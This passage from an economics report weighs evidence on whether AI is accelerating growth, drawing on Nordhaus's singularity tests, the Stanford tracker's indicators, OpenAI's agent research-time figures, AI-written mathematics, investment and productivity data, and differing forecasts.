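These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI progress, and they apply to an observer who knows an unrealistic amount. This observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives, and knows the original pace, how strong the acceleration would be if it existed, and when it would have begun. The observer also decides only once, after a fixed number of improvements. Someone who checked after every improvement would raise more false alarms. If the original pace is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the number of improvements needed to be about 1.59 times as high, or 46 improvements of 10%, though they have not proved this. If the strength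 of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect with that many improvements.

A few uneventful years would not rule out a software explosion either. Li and colleagues combine their model with one of the published ranges for the return to research, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74% chance that the return exceeds one, which is the condition for an explosion once AI does all the research. If it exceeds one, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The long waits come from returns barely above one, which make progress accelerate very slowly.

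### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), by the economist William Nordhaus, looks for early signs of faster growth in data on capital and income. In its model, acceleration comes from computers and software replacing labour, not from the research loop. Computers and software improve at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth rises without limit because an economy can produce more capital but not more workers. If the elasticity is below one, scarce labour holds growth back however good the computers get.

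In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth explodes after about 70 years. He defines a singularity as growth above 20% a year, which the simulated economy reaches when capital's share of income passes 80%.

He applied six tests to American data up to about 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues three of them and adds other measures, for a total of twelve indicators. The table shows its ratings on 1 July 2026.

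| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's rating in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above one | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one | Dropped, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative: growth peaked in the 1950s | No evidence |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Weakly positive: 80% around 2100 | Strong evidence |
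| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Weakly positive: more than 100 years away | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Rapid productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

Nordhaus tested whether official figures miss growth by looking at industries that use information technology but do not produce it. If their computers were improving faster than the figures show, these industries would appear to get more output from the same inputs. He found no broad sign of this.

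He also examined 89 kinds of consumer spending since 1929 to see whether people spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. That share has fallen slightly, which slows growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

Stanford's verdict in 2026 is similar: two indicators show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six show none, which the lab does not consider decisive. The lab compares each indicator with the level that the earlier trend gives for 2010, allowing for random variation, and rates a value in the top 5% of the expected range as strong evidence. A strong rating does not necessarily mean that an indicator is rising faster, because one that has kept rising at its old pace can also receive it. Both indicators with strong ratings, the capital share and the share of software and R&D in business assets,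 are continuing long upward trends. The indicators for growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity show no break.

The capital share is also close to Nordhaus's projection. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), American workers outside farming received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% will reach 80% around 2096 if it keeps rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, the trend Nordhaus used. However, it includes depreciation, rents and monopoly profits, so it can rise even if machines aren't replacing workers.

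A straight line is also the wrong shape for his own model. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to

(effective capital per worker)^0.2

where effective capital counts both the amount of capital and its productivity. The ratio is now about 0.9, and a capital share of 80% means a ratio of 4. Effective capital per worker would have to rise about 1,800-fold to get there. At 10% a year this takes 78 years, but at 30% a year it takes 28. The projected date therefore depends mostly on whether AI makes effective capital grow much faster than it has in the past, and past trends can't settle that.

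Critics in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* similarly object that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-run data and a model with strong assumptions about technological change. Other models do not share those assumptions. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives infinite output in finite time from the accumulation of data and capital, and lists easy substitution between capital and labour as one difference between Nordhaus's model and its own. Failing his first test would not rule out growth of this kind. The tests are better at showing that an acceleration has not yet spread through the economy than at showing that none is coming.

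### AI's share of research work

The most direct evidence about the research loop comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how long AI agents run on tasks for its research staff. These agents are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, here mostly by writing and running code. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI services a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

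*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But the figure measures running time, and nobody knows how much research an agent-day produces. OpenAI's research effort would be 4.1 times what its staff could do alone if an agent-day produced as much as a human day, but only 1.3 times if it produced a tenth as much.

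OpenAI's other figures suggest that people are still essential. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January at several levels of task difficulty, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. The company expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures.

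Safety decisions can distort the measures too. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer and moved its most capable models to more secure systems. A dip in research activity during such a period does not mean ideas have become harder to find.

It is still unclear how much all this work speeds up improvements in AI methods. Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports to estimate that the loop was a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires, but getting stronger. To sharpen the estimate, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The efficiency figures would be especially useful, because if efficiency improved faster and faster while staff and computing power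 stayed constant, that would be acceleration in the sense the theory requires.

### AI-generated mathematics

Results from the autumn of 2026 leave little doubt that AI can produce new ideas. Li and colleagues describe two of the main events. In September, OpenAI announced that AI had proved that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer can check one version of the proof. On 6 October, the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error.

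This is strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people already know. It also makes it more plausible that AI workers could supply the research effort, L, in the idea production function. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check many proofs and no one has to wait for an experiment, build a factory or persuade customers to change what they buy.

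The manuscripts also cannot show whether research is accelerating. The test Li and colleagues describe requires knowing when each separate improvement arrived, but OpenAI released hundreds of results on one day. Some of the results are closely related, and some matter far more than others. Even a rising monthly count would partly reflect how much computing power the company used for mathematics. Estimating a return to research would require data on that computing power and some measure of how valuable the results are. Linking the results to economic growth would also require knowing how many of them improve AI or anything else people produce.

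### Investment

The economic part of the loop requires output to pay for more AI, which is clearly happening. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice as high, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The paper argues that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion, so their spending shows how large a boom they expect.

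The companies may be wrong, and they may also be investing to take business from one another. A data centre that mostly wins customers from a competitor can be profitable without adding much to world output. Spending on buildings and chips also counts towards GDP as soon as it occurs, so GDP can rise before AI has made anyone more productive.

Even these sums are far below the optimal investment in some models. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a simulation with Epoch AI's GATE model in which the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. The five companies actually spent 1.5% of that. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for uncertain returns and for benefits that AI companies cannot capture, the optimum fell only to about 15% of world output. They are not sure why the gap is so large. Investors could be overlooking an enormous opportunity,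 or they could know about obstacles that the model leaves out.

Interest rates are a second indicator of what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return for lending. Stanford's tracker rates the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence of transformation, but government borrowing and other ordinary causes can also raise interest rates. The tracker also shows that electricity generation has grown slightly faster than usual, while total energy use has not.

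### Adoption and productivity

AI can raise productivity only where people use it. Generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in the United States in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If it made people a third more productive during those hours, the rise in use would have increased overall productivity by about half a percent, a worthwhile gain but one that is easy to miss in national statistics.

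Employment data show some sign that AI is replacing workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms that use the same payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while it has grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI instead of working with it. But these young workers made up only 7.4% of the sample, and employment across all ages grew by 1.1% a year even in the most exposed occupations. Other researchers attribute some of the fall in hiring to remote work or say it began before ChatGPT.

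In the latest figures, for the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to put that quarter in context.

| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 4.9 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.3 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
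| Since 1947 | 2.2 |

Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the dozen years before, but only about as fast as its average since 1947. The quarterly figure is too noisy to add much. The bureau had put it at 3.6% a month earlier, and the revision since then is twice as large as the increase in growth that a decade on the hyperbolic path would bring.

Economists disagree about how much of the recovery AI explains. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), thinks AI contributed a lot because output in information and communication industries rose in late 2025 while their employment fell. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns against reading that much into the data. It notes that the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official budget projections, began in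 February 2026 to assume that AI will raise output per worker. If the gains do not arrive, the government will collect less revenue than it expects.

Total factor productivity is a better test than output per hour, which also rises when companies buy more equipment for each worker. Stanford's mid-2026 data showed no break from its recent levels. A general acceleration would also have to reach manufacturing, where output per hour fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter. These data are compatible with a useful contribution from AI, but they do not show growth rising with the size of the economy, and they cover only the United States.

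### What forecasters expect

People who expect rapid acceleration usually base their argument on what happens when AI can do most work. In GATE's standard simulation, growth passes 20% a year when AI has automated about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50% to 70%. With three added obstacles, including workers who never move to the tasks that AI cannot do, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation. But the standard simulation also projected 23% growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho, writing in June 2025, considered extremely unlikely. They think the model is a reason not to dismiss explosive growth, but that confidence in either direction is misplaced.

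The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less. Potlogea and Ho cite his estimate that AI will add under 2% to American GDP over ten years, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. The estimate depends on how many tasks AI will do profitably and how much money it will save on each. It leaves out any loop in which AI workers find the ideas that produce better AI workers, so the disagreement is mainly about whether such a loop will operate soon. Ten years of output data would not settle the disagreement if the loop started slowly. After a decade on the hyperbolic path in the first table, output is about 3% above its steady-growth level, not much more than Acemoglu's estimate.

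A third group expects growth to slow because populations are ageing and research is becoming less productive. Roodman leans towards this view when he sets his fitted curve aside. The International Monetary Fund's July 2026 forecasts for 2026 and 2027 stay close to the recent trend, but two years is too short to test for a lasting slowdown or a takeoff.

Forecasts of AI's abilities differ just as widely, partly because they concern different milestones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it already had a system that could do the work of a research intern, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach a much broader milestone, outperforming 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June,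 reports that the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding forecasting record, said 2047, assuming that AI reaches the milestone by 2100.

These dates are compatible, since AI could automate its own development long before it can do every office job well. In that case, software would accelerate first, and GWP might follow only decades later. But the respondents answered before the autumn's mathematical results and before OpenAI's agents began to run for longer than its researchers worked. Their next answers will show how much those events changed their minds.

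### Observations that would change the outlook

Anyone tracking these measures should choose the thresholds in advance, because with twelve indicators and a new reading every month, a few will cross some line by chance. One possible threshold is world growth averaging more than 5% for three years, excluding a rebound from a recession. Under the earlier assumption about annual variation, that would be more than two standard errors above 3%.

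| View | Observations in its favour | Observations against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid acceleration is coming soon | The efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in less and less time while staff and computing power stay constant. Agents finish research tasks lasting weeks without human help. | AI does nearly all the research at leading companies, but algorithms improve no faster than before. Progress stalls whenever computing power stops growing. |
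| AI will bring modest gains | Most firms use AI heavily, but total factor productivity grows no faster than in past decades. Spending shifts toward work that AI cannot do. | World growth averages over 5% for three years without a recession beforehand. Productivity accelerates in construction, manufacturing and medicine as well as software. |
| Growth will slow | Productivity growth declines as the number of human researchers levels off, even though they use AI. Companies cut AI investment because profits fall short. | Growth at the frontier rises for a decade while the number of human researchers stays constant or falls. |
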